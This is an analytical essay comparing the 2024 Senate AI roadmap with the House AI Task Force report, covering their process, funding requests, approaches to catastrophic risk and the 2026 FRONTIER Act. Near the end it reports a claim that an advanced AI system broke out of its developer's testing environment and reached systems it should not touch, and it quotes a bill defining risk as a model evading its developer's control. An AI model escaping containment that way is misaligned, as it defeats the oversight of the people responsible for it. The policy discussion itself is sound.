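# The House AI Task Force report and the Senate AI roadmap compared

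## How the Senate and the House each went about it

In 2024 each chamber of the U.S. Congress produced a bipartisan document on artificial intelligence policy. On May 15 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On December 17 a House Task Force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu of California, published a report of more than 250 pages.

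Neither document was a bill, neither chamber voted on its own document, and no committee had to act on either. For a proposal to become law, a member must first introduce it as a bill, which goes to the committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee with power over that subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, or it can do nothing, which is how most bills end. The House passes bills by simple majority, while the Senate in practice needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. A bill lapses if it is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends.

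An authorization permits a program and may set a ceiling on its spending, but only an appropriation provides the money. Congress normally passes appropriations separately every year, and it can also pass emergency appropriations outside the yearly budget and its caps.

AI fits the committee system badly because it affects medicine, banking, defense, copyright and many other areas, and different committees have jurisdiction over each. The Senate and the House dealt with this problem differently.

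### The Senate's briefings and forums

Schumer, then the majority leader, set out a plan in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework For Artificial Intelligence*, offered a set of aims and a new way of working. The aims were the SAFE Innovation framework. Innovation was the "north star", and the four letters stood for conditions on it:

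- Security meant keeping AI out of the hands of hostile states and criminal groups, and also protecting workers whose jobs it might take.
- Accountability covered the exploitation of children and vulnerable customers, racial bias in hiring, and the use of artists' work without credit or pay.
- Foundations meant democratic norms, elections above all.
- Explainability meant that a user should be able to learn in simple terms why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer thought this perhaps the hardest of the four, and did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms.

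Schumer's alternative to ordinary hearings was the AI Insight Forum. In a hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each member then gets five minutes for questions. Schumer argued that AI would have changed into something else by the time Congress learned about it that way, and that lawmakers had little past legislation to build on. He wanted experts who disagreed to sit around one table and argue while senators listened. Committees would remain the "key drivers" of legislation, and Axios (2023) noted that day that their chairs would still have to propose the bills.

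Three briefings for senators only preceded the forums. About 70 senators attended the classified one on July 11, 2023, and heard from speakers including the director of national intelligence and the deputy defense secretary, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. The working group later said the series culminated in that session, though the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023) places another briefing in late July. After the classified session, Schumer said comprehensive legislation would take "not years, and not days and weeks, but months", according to the law firm Akin's note *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023).

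The nine forums ran from September to December 2023. The headcounts below come from the participant lists in the roadmap's appendix.

| Date (2023) | Forum | Participants listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 13 | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| October 24 | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| November 1 | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
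| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 |

That makes 174 places, filled by 169 people because five appear twice. The working group wrote "more than 150", and *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives 165 guests. The difference probably comes from the first forum, where the list seems to include colleagues who accompanied a main speaker, such as Meta's Nick Clegg alongside Mark Zuckerberg.

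The senators acted as moderators. At the first forum, each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*. Schumer counted more than 60 senators that day. Attendance was much lower at the eighth and ninth forums. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, lists only two senators besides the four hosts at any part of the eighth, and five at the ninth.

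In the roadmap, the working group defended the arrangement by saying that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The forums were meant to complement hearings and bring together people who were "too often siloed from one another". The workforce forum gives this argument some support. It included executives from Microsoft and Mastercard, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, and officials of five unions, and it is hard to see which single committee would have called them all. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that the first forum was speeding up her committee's work, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023).

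The weakness of the Senate's approach was that the working group could collect advice but relied on the committees to use it. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in," Rounds said after the last forum, as Miller recorded. By the following May, Majority Leader Schumer had stopped promising one comprehensive bill. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) quotes him as unwilling to wait for "one huge comprehensive plan"; committees would turn the roadmap into separate bills as each became ready.

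### Objections to the closed doors

The press and public could not attend the forums, and the first drew complaints before it began. The Republican senator Josh Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and wanted the executives to testify in public. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that senators had to sit and "ask no questions", Axios (2023) reported. She had already complained that the industry would be lobbying Congress with nobody there to push back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*.

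That last charge was an overstatement, but an understandable one given the guest list. The roadmap lists 31 people for the first forum, 16 of them under the name of a technology company and three under film and aerospace trade associations. Unions and civil rights organizations had three places each. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, put the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion. They also described Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias, as the only academic invited. More than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer to ask for a voice, according to Axios (2023). The Motion Picture Association and the Writers Guild had seats, but nobody represented artists who work with the technology.

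Later forums were generally more mixed. By Miller's count, 13 of the 127 attendees at the first seven forums came from unions. Miller judged the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Of its 21 participants, two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union, while many of the others came from technology and defense firms.

Schumer replied that the group at the table was "balanced and diverse" and told reporters that future forums could be open to the public, but all nine stayed private. People who had attended offered a better defense. Raji said the organizers had taken "a lot of care" over balance. Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso, attended the seventh forum and told Lazzaro that nobody there was trying to create a partisan moment for television, and that the senators' questions were strong and well informed. Capps was an invited guest,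 so his account is a sympathetic one, but his point is easy to understand for anyone who has watched a televised technology hearing. The working group also published links to written statements from most participants, which partly addresses the objection.

The senators also summarized what participants in each forum had agreed, and outsiders could not check most of these summaries. The one for the national security forum can be compared with other accounts. It says the participants agreed that staying ahead of adversaries would take "robust investments", and the rest concerns China, military uses and the Pentagon's access to AI. Matthew Biggs, the one union president present, told Miller that he pushed back when companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI", and that he demanded strict oversight of the spending. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center submitted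 statements objecting to security agencies' exemptions from AI safeguards. The summary includes none of this. Biggs may well have accepted the case for investment, so the word "agreed" need not be false, but the summary leaves out the disagreement over how to spend the money and regulate the agencies.

### The House Task Force

The House started later, when AI legislation had stalled despite the forums, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). On February 20, 2024, the Office of the Speaker (2024) announced that Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had created a Task Force and appointed twelve members each. They asked only for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and policy proposals "developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction". The Task Force would not write legislation, according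 to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. Its work ended when it delivered the report, less than three weeks before the 118th Congress closed, so any bills would have to come from the next Congress.

Of its two leaders, Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and Lieu studied computer science. The other 22 members ranged politically from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Eric Burlison and Michael Cloud on the right, and together the members sat on twenty committees. Johnson and Jeffries both pointed to that spread. The House drew its group from its committees, while the Senate's group worked alongside them. The practical advantage of the House approach is that a member who has argued over a recommendation on bank lending or medical devices goes back to a committee that can turn it into a bill, and already knows where the other party stands. French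 Hill, one of the twelve Republicans, became chairman of the Financial Services Committee weeks after the report came out.

Four senators can agree on a text fairly quickly, but twenty-four House members with committee interests to protect need wording that all of them can sign, which probably favors findings over commitments.

The Task Force heard from more than 100 experts in topic-specific panels and roundtables with chief executives. Individual members also sought advice on their own; Ami Bera, for example, asked health care organizations for information, according to Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*.

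Little evidence suggests that the House sessions were more open than the Senate's. House rules require committees to hold hearings in public unless members vote to close them, but a task force that the leadership sets up is not a committee. Johnson and Jeffries promised a report, not public sessions. Kudrin and colleagues list six appendices to the report. One covers the Task Force's events, but none collects witness statements. Judged only by published witness statements, the Senate left the fuller public record, despite the complaints about its secrecy.

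### Who spoke to both

At least seven people advised both chambers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights attended the Senate's first Insight Forum. Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology attended the second.

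The seven names on both lists are a small part of either, so the overlap does not show that the two chambers heard the same evidence. But their views span most of the debate over AI policy. Andreessen is among the best-known opponents of AI regulation, and Tegmark's institute organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. If the House report treats some danger more lightly than the roadmap does, it is very unlikely to be because nobody had warned of it.

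The participant lists don't show how much influence each person had. The Senate held a separate forum on long-term risk, yet Tegmark attended the one on innovation. The two documents also had different authors and came out at different times, the roadmap six months before the November 2024 election and the House report six weeks after it. One document from each chamber is not enough to separate the effects of participants, authors and timing, but the choice of participants looks like one of the weaker influences.

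### Length and layout

Accounts of the House report disagree about its length and number of recommendations. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, give 253 pages and 89 recommendations, while Kudrin and colleagues give 273 pages and 85. The difference in page counts probably comes from unnumbered front matter. The recommendation counts differ because the Task Force itself gave two figures, 85 in Obernolte and Lieu's covering letter and 89 in the body of the report. All accounts agree on 66 key findings and 15 chapters, which follow a statement of seven principles.

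The roadmap consists mostly of bullet points in which the senators encourage "the relevant committees" to consider, explore or develop something. It has no numbered findings or recommendations, and roughly its last ten pages contain the participant lists and forum summaries. Its eight policy headings match the topics of the second to ninth forums one for one. The House chapters seem to follow the House's committee structure more closely. The chapters on Agriculture, Small Business, Financial Services, and Education and Workforce each correspond to a standing committee. No House chapter has a title like the roadmap's "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

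## How much money each document asked for

The Senate roadmap encourages the Appropriations Committee and the executive branch, under the first of its eight policy headings, on innovation, to raise spending as soon as possible to "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". Part of the increase would come through the yearly budget. The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also wanted the committee to draft an emergency appropriation to "fill the gap" between current spending and the target.

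Spending caps covered fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*, judged that further increases would be very difficult without special measures. Schumer was a main author of one such measure, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided emergency money for semiconductor manufacturing and research.

Some news coverage understated the request. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) reported it as $32 billion over three years, or under $11 billion a year, but the roadmap clearly states that the sum is annual.

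### What the money was for

The senators listed priorities for the emergency money but put no price on any of them. The main ones were:

- A research effort across the Energy and Commerce departments, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA and other agencies, including work to make government data usable for AI.
- CHIPS and Science Act programs that Congress had authorized but not fully funded, such as NSF's technology directorate, regional technology hubs and advanced computing at the Energy Department.
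- The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. The CREATE AI Act would authorize it.
- "AI Grand Challenge" programs, modeled partly on those of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the private XPRIZE.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for AI testing, the US AI Safety Institute and a backlog of building maintenance.
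- The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, for staff and better computer systems.

Later in its list, the roadmap includes grants to local election offices and money to modernize federal computer systems. Its term "AI innovation" therefore covers more than AI research, which complicates any comparison with the spending record.

A second list, which had no total, covered defense items, including DARPA's AI work, Pentagon supercomputing and the assessment of AI-enhanced weapons threats. At the press conference, Schumer said the defense sum would be "probably about as large as the non-defense", Ambrose reported. That would bring the whole request to roughly $64 billion a year.

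The request would have subsidized the AI industry only to the extent that companies received the money. Most of the listed items would have gone to agencies, national laboratories and academic research, though companies could expect some of the chip research and grand challenge money. Matthew Biggs, the union president at the national security forum, had wanted strict oversight of any such spending, but the list sets no conditions for supervising it. Rounds defended the request by saying the money would "pay dividends to the taxpayers" in the long term, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024).

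### Where the $32 billion came from

The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) argued that federal research money was not keeping up with the field. It also said that industry was drawing professors and graduate students out of universities, that the country was training too few people, and that technical and ethical standards lagged behind the technology. It recommended that the government prioritize work that might attract little private investment, such as testing AI systems, making them robust against attack and protecting personal privacy.

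The commissioners proposed doubling spending every year from a baseline of about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 (a federal fiscal year begins in the October before the calendar year it is named for). NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives $2 billion for 2022, $4 billion for 2023, $8 billion for 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026. The last figure appears to be the fifth doubling, not the sum of a set of costed programs. It did have a rough benchmark in federal spending on biomedical research, which the trade publication MeriTalk noted it would bring AI close to. The commissioners called all the amounts in the table "initial estimates".

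The senators kept NSCAI's total but dropped much of its plan for spending the money. NSCAI had wanted funding to rise gradually over five years, and it wanted a new National Technology Foundation to help spend it, with its own budget growing to $20 billion a year. The roadmap's list relies mostly on existing agencies, and the senators wanted the full amount as soon as possible. The agencies probably could not have spent it well that quickly. All federal research on computing, networking and software, including defense, came to $11.2 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The senators' target for non-defense AI alone was nearly three times that amount.

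In his remark about defense, Schumer departed even further from NSCAI's figures, suggesting four times the $8 billion a year it had proposed for the Pentagon's AI research.

### The House's position

House Republican leaders objected to new research spending within weeks of the roadmap's release. In June 2024 Axios reported on a meeting of Majority Leader Steve Scalise, Republican committee chairs and Republican members of the House's AI group. One unnamed person in the room said that the members opposed the roadmap and that House Republicans would not support bills that created agencies, required licenses or spent money on research and development.

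Young replied that the two sides were close: "We're actually in agreement — no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime." He did not mention money. He also said that everything with a chance of moving in the Senate that year fitted the House Republicans' views. This was probably right, but only because the $32 billion no longer had a chance of moving. A Young spokesperson told Axios that smaller bills such as the CREATE AI Act, which authorized no new funds, were the "base hits" to pass. The chambers disagreed on the roadmap's largest request, but the split was not purely between parties, as Rounds and Young, who had both signed the roadmap, are Republicans.

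Lieu, the Task Force's Democratic leader, said he was surprised at how unfamiliar Scalise was with its work. Still, the Task Force could not publish a bipartisan report without its twelve Republicans, so a large spending target was unlikely from the start.

The research chapter of the House report supports much the same work as the roadmap: fundamental research, shared research infrastructure, and the science of evaluating AI systems. The House report seems to set no overall sum for this work. Axios's December 2024 coverage of the release mentioned no funding target and quoted a recommendation that agencies get "sufficient resources" for managing their data, which leaves the amount to whoever writes the budget. The Task Force also named no specific bills, because members disagreed over language. The roadmap endorsed the AI Grand Challenges Act by name, but Obernolte and Lieu left it out of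 their report, although they sponsored the House version.

At the press conference for the House report, Obernolte said that "certainly resources includes monetary resources," but added that many of the departments already had enough, Axios reported. His position was that Congress should fund particular shortfalls as it finds them, which stops short of endorsing the Senate request. He also said that AI could streamline government work, so backing these agencies need not conflict with the incoming administration's efficiency drive.

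There were good arguments for restraint. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* reports that private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. That is more than three times the Senate's target. A government under spending caps has reason to ask what its own spending would add, and to see first what existing programs can do. An emergency appropriation would also have let Congress avoid the caps without deciding which other spending AI should displace.

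The reply is that private money goes mostly to work that investors expect to profit from, and little of it reaches university laboratories studying how AI systems fail. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after the commission closed, argued in a September 2024 paper that federal research funding had stagnated and that Congress had underfunded the CHIPS and Science Act. SCSP (2024) considered this gap a threat to American technological dominance. Rounds made the competitive argument more bluntly, saying that China "spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development", as Insurance Journal reported. He presumably meant government spending, since the claim is hard to believe if it includes private investment.

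On balance, the case for more public research funding is persuasive where companies have little reason to pay, as with independent testing and computing for universities, but it does not justify the specific figure of $32 billion. Computing researchers, who stand to gain from either approach, were content with the direction of both documents. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) credits both chambers with "saying the right things" about research and asks for legislation to follow.

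### What the government spent

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, publishes federal AI research figures each year. Its totals include the Defense Department and DARPA, which the table below leaves out for 2024 to 2026. The 2023 figure comes from an older table by NITRD, the federal program that collects the numbers, and may include some defense research.

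| Fiscal year | NSCAI's schedule | Non-defense AI research | Distance from $32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | $28.9 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | $28.9 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) | $28.7 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) | $29.8 billion |

In fiscal 2023, spending was within a billion dollars of the commission's schedule. Ambrose wrote in 2024 that the government had not come close to the pace, which is true if the pace means a strict doubling from 2020 but a little harsh on spending through fiscal 2023. The large gap opened after that, when the schedule rose to $8 billion and then $16 billion while spending stayed almost flat.

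These figures count only research and development. About half of the 2024 amount went to programs mainly about AI, and the other half was the AI portion of broader programs in areas such as robotics, data management and cybersecurity. NIH alone accounts for about two-fifths of the total, mostly through these broader programs. A stricter definition of AI research would widen the gap between spending and the senators' target. The roadmap's broader category, "AI innovation," would narrow it by including election grants, export-control staff and computer upgrades, but no official series measures that category. Under any reasonable definition, the government was spending roughly a tenth of what the senators asked for.

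The 2026 figure of $2.2 billion is less certain than the others because it is the president's request, sent to Congress in May 2025, not what Congress approved. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to spend more on this research than the requests propose, so the final number is probably higher. The request is still about a third lower than the 2025 estimate, and NIH and NSF account for more than three-quarters of the reduction. The commission had scheduled $32 billion for 2026.

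### The research resource and CAISI

Two items on the Senate's list survived in a smaller form. NAIRR began as a pilot program in 2024, and the senators wanted Congress to make it permanent by passing the CREATE AI Act and then to fund it. The act did not become law before that Congress ended. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for Obernolte's bill with the same purpose, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte argued, much as NSCAI had five years earlier, that as advanced AI requires more computing power, research might move out of public view and into a few large companies unless universities have access to that computing power too.

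The same day, the committee unanimously advanced another Obernolte bill, which would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026.

Obernolte, who in 2024 had thought many departments already had what they needed, called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, still only about 0.3% of the roadmap's yearly target, and then withdrew it. He told the committee that it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed, but he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure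 but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Both bills still had to pass the House and the Senate, and the center would also need an appropriation.

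## How each document treated catastrophic risk

The four senators and the House Task Force both wanted the government to get better at testing AI systems, but they differed over dangers that no test had yet confirmed, such as a model that helps someone build a mass-casualty weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. The senators wanted committees to start planning for these dangers, while the Task Force wanted Congress to concentrate on demonstrable harm, at least for openly published models.

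### The forum on AI risks

The roadmap's introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" last among the risks that brought the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group together, after job losses, doubts about how existing law applies, and changes in national security. The eighth Insight Forum dealt with those scenarios directly.

Its participants held very different views. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, had signed the 2023 pause letter. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. The skeptics included Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI sent its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and Anthropic sent a co-founder,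 Jared Kaplan. Rocco Casagrande came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Others, such as Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, work mainly on harms that AI is already causing.

The senators' summary states that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern about catastrophic and existential risks". Several wanted to keep the focus on existing and short-term harms, and argued that work on these would better prepare the country for long-term ones. Participants agreed that more research was needed, including standard baselines for assessing risk.

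This summary is more believable than the national security forum's, which left out the dissent. But the agreement it records is slight, because someone who fears human extinction and someone who finds that fear absurd can both support more research without conceding anything.

### What the senators asked committees to do

Participants in the forums had suggested several ways to decide which AI systems need rules. Some were based on technical specifications, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, and others on use, so that a hiring tool would face different rules from a medical one. The senators preferred a third approach and asked committees to consider a "capabilities-based" risk regime, with rules that depend on what a system can do. A chatbot sold for drafting emails would then face the same rules as one sold to laboratories if both could help design a pathogen.

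A capabilities-based regime ties the rules to the danger, but someone has to measure the danger first, and the methods for doing so were immature in 2024. The senators recognized this and wanted committees to explore "proxy metrics" for capabilities that tests could not yet measure directly. They gave no examples, but training computation is the obvious candidate, because developers can count it and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A capabilities-based regime might therefore have started with the kind of technical threshold that the senators had passed over.

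The roadmap's other proposals on severe risks come from two of its chapters, on safeguarding against AI risks and on national security:

| Subject | What the senators encouraged committees to do |
| --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Develop a framework for when the law should require it |
| Open and closed models | Investigate the policy implications of different ways to release a model |
| Sharing information about risks | Explore whether companies and the government need a dedicated center |
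| Artificial general intelligence | Define it better, estimate its likelihood and risks, and then develop a policy framework |
| Export controls | Develop a framework for when, "or if", to place them on powerful AI systems |
| Classification | Develop a framework for when a system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands to count as classified |
| Biological weapons | Consider the advice of two national commissions, including on how to keep adversaries from acquiring what they need |

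Almost all of the Senate roadmap's requests on catastrophic risk are preparation for a later decision. Only one of the six requests in the safeguarding chapter is explicitly for legislation, which would fund or otherwise advance research on managing AI risks. Under the others, committees would support, investigate, explore, consider or develop a framework. In the chapter's most direct sentence, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". The roadmap attached no penalty to this, and few industry standards existed for catastrophic risks. It also did not propose an office to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A bill in the same U.S. Congress, S. 5616, would have created one, called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office.

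Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The senators acknowledged that experts don't agree on a definition or on a threshold for declaring that AGI has been built, but they still asked committees to work out how likely it was and how much harm it could do. Both requests were more unusual for a legislature than their wording suggests.

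The other is classification. The senators suggested drawing on the Energy Department's treatment of "Restricted Data", the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help. If Congress applied that rule to AI, the government could bar a company from publishing or selling a model it had trained with its own money. The senators asked only for a way to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to classify, but the likely result would be a ban on its release.

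The best argument for the senators' approach is that if Congress waits until a danger is certain before it decides who should test for it, what counts as a failure and who may stop a release, it will make those decisions during an emergency. Frameworks also do less harm than restrictions if they prove unnecessary. A committee that drew up a test for classifying AI models and never used it would have wasted little effort.

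### The House's test for open models

None of the House report's 15 chapters is devoted to catastrophic risk or to AGI. Its fullest treatment of such dangers appears to be in seven pages on open and closed systems. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

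The Task Force judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of tools and information already available. If a library book explains how a disease spreads as well as a model does, the model's marginal risk on that point is close to zero. By this standard, the Task Force found limited evidence for restricting open models. It recommended that Congress focus on "demonstrable harms and physical threats". It also recommended a review of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and looked to controls on the physical tools an attacker would need. It cautioned that future systems may require a different approach.

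There is a good case for this position as well. The drawbacks of restricting open models are fairly certain. Universities, small companies and independent safety researchers would lose models they can inspect and adapt, and the few companies with large closed models would gain. The benefit depends on a danger nobody had measured well. Nearly any general-purpose tool could conceivably help a criminal, so a legislature that acts on conceivable harm has no obvious limit on what to restrict.

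Opponents of AI regulation welcomed the House report. In comments that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, praised it for "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigns for open-source AI, called the findings on open models and small business "excellent for those trying to build something new with AI" in From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*.

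Safety advocates had mixed reactions to the Task Force report. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, told Iyer and Hendrix that dealing with harms after they happen was "insufficient to address AI safety concerns". It wanted Congress to require safety measures early in a product's development. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for stronger rules on advanced AI, commended the report. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, was glad that the Task Force had recognized some risks as "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". The group's main reservation, given in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024), was that "more work will be needed to develop appropriate laws".

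Chilson and Green-Lowe could both approve of the report because the Task Force had postponed the question of future systems. Chilson's word "rejecting" is too strong, since the report allows for a different approach later. Some of the difference between the two chambers also comes from scope. In an appendix, the Task Force listed export controls and biotechnology among the subjects it had left for later, and the senators had made some of their boldest suggestions about those two subjects.

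### An open model and a biological weapon

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that may help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Testers have found that it answers some relevant questions better than a search engine does. Nobody knows whether a novice could use those answers to produce a working weapon, and it would be irresponsible to test this fully.

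If committees had built the system the Senate roadmap describes, a company would first have to find out what its model can do before releasing it. Where the company could not test a danger directly, it would use a proxy, such as the model's score on written problems about laboratory work. If the result exceeded a level set in law, the company might have to add protections, keep the model closed or, in an extreme case, treat it as classified. None of these requirements existed in 2024, and the company would have received only encouragement.

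The Task Force's test starts by comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the internet and a library. Unless the model made a substantial difference, Congress would place no requirements on the company that developed it. Instead, government agencies would have to review the biological threat, and suppliers of the physical tools would face requirements. A company that makes synthetic DNA, for example, might have to check its customers and their orders. One advantage is that a supplier who refuses a dangerous order stops the attacker whichever model gave the advice, including a foreign one that Congress cannot regulate.

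Waiting for convincing evidence is risky because if it arrives a year after release, the company cannot recall the weights, which people will have copied. Marginal risk also has a baseline problem, because each new open model becomes part of the "already available" information against which people judge the next one. Ten models could each add a little help and pass the test, even though the tenth gives a novice far more help than anyone had before the first.

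The two approaches are compatible. The senators also wanted safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens, and listed them under defense spending. The senators and the Task Force disagreed on a narrower question, whether Congress should prepare to require developers to test a model before publishing it. For a model like the one in this example, the senators had the better argument, because a required test delays a harmless model by some weeks, while the release of a harmful one is permanent. The case is weaker for ordinary models, and a law requiring every small developer to run such tests would do the damage that the Task Force feared.

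Later evidence has strengthened the senators' position without settling the matter. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. Being unable to rule out that risk does not show that the model was dangerous, and the model was closed. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had that week broken out of "its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). She did not name the system or mention any injury or damage, so the incident reveals little about weapons. It is still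 a problem for a policy that waits for physical harm, because a developer's loss of control over a model is a warning even when nobody gets hurt.

### The FRONTIER Act

Houchin was explaining her support for a new bill. Obernolte, who had led the Task Force, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

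The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
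- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The casualty and damage figures match those in California's law on frontier models, as Counsel Stack reproduces it.

A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heavier duties depend on the combined size of the developer and its affiliates over the previous three years.

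| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verification organization |

A developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model. It would have to do the same for use inside the company. The senators had written about release and deployment but had not addressed internal use.

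The yearly audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, while the licensed assessment checks whether the framework and the company's precautions are adequate. The verification organization that does the assessment has a reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In the June draft, the director of the government's AI testing center, CAISI, would have issued these licenses, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

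In the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This allows a very useful model to carry considerable risk, and reasonable assessors could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

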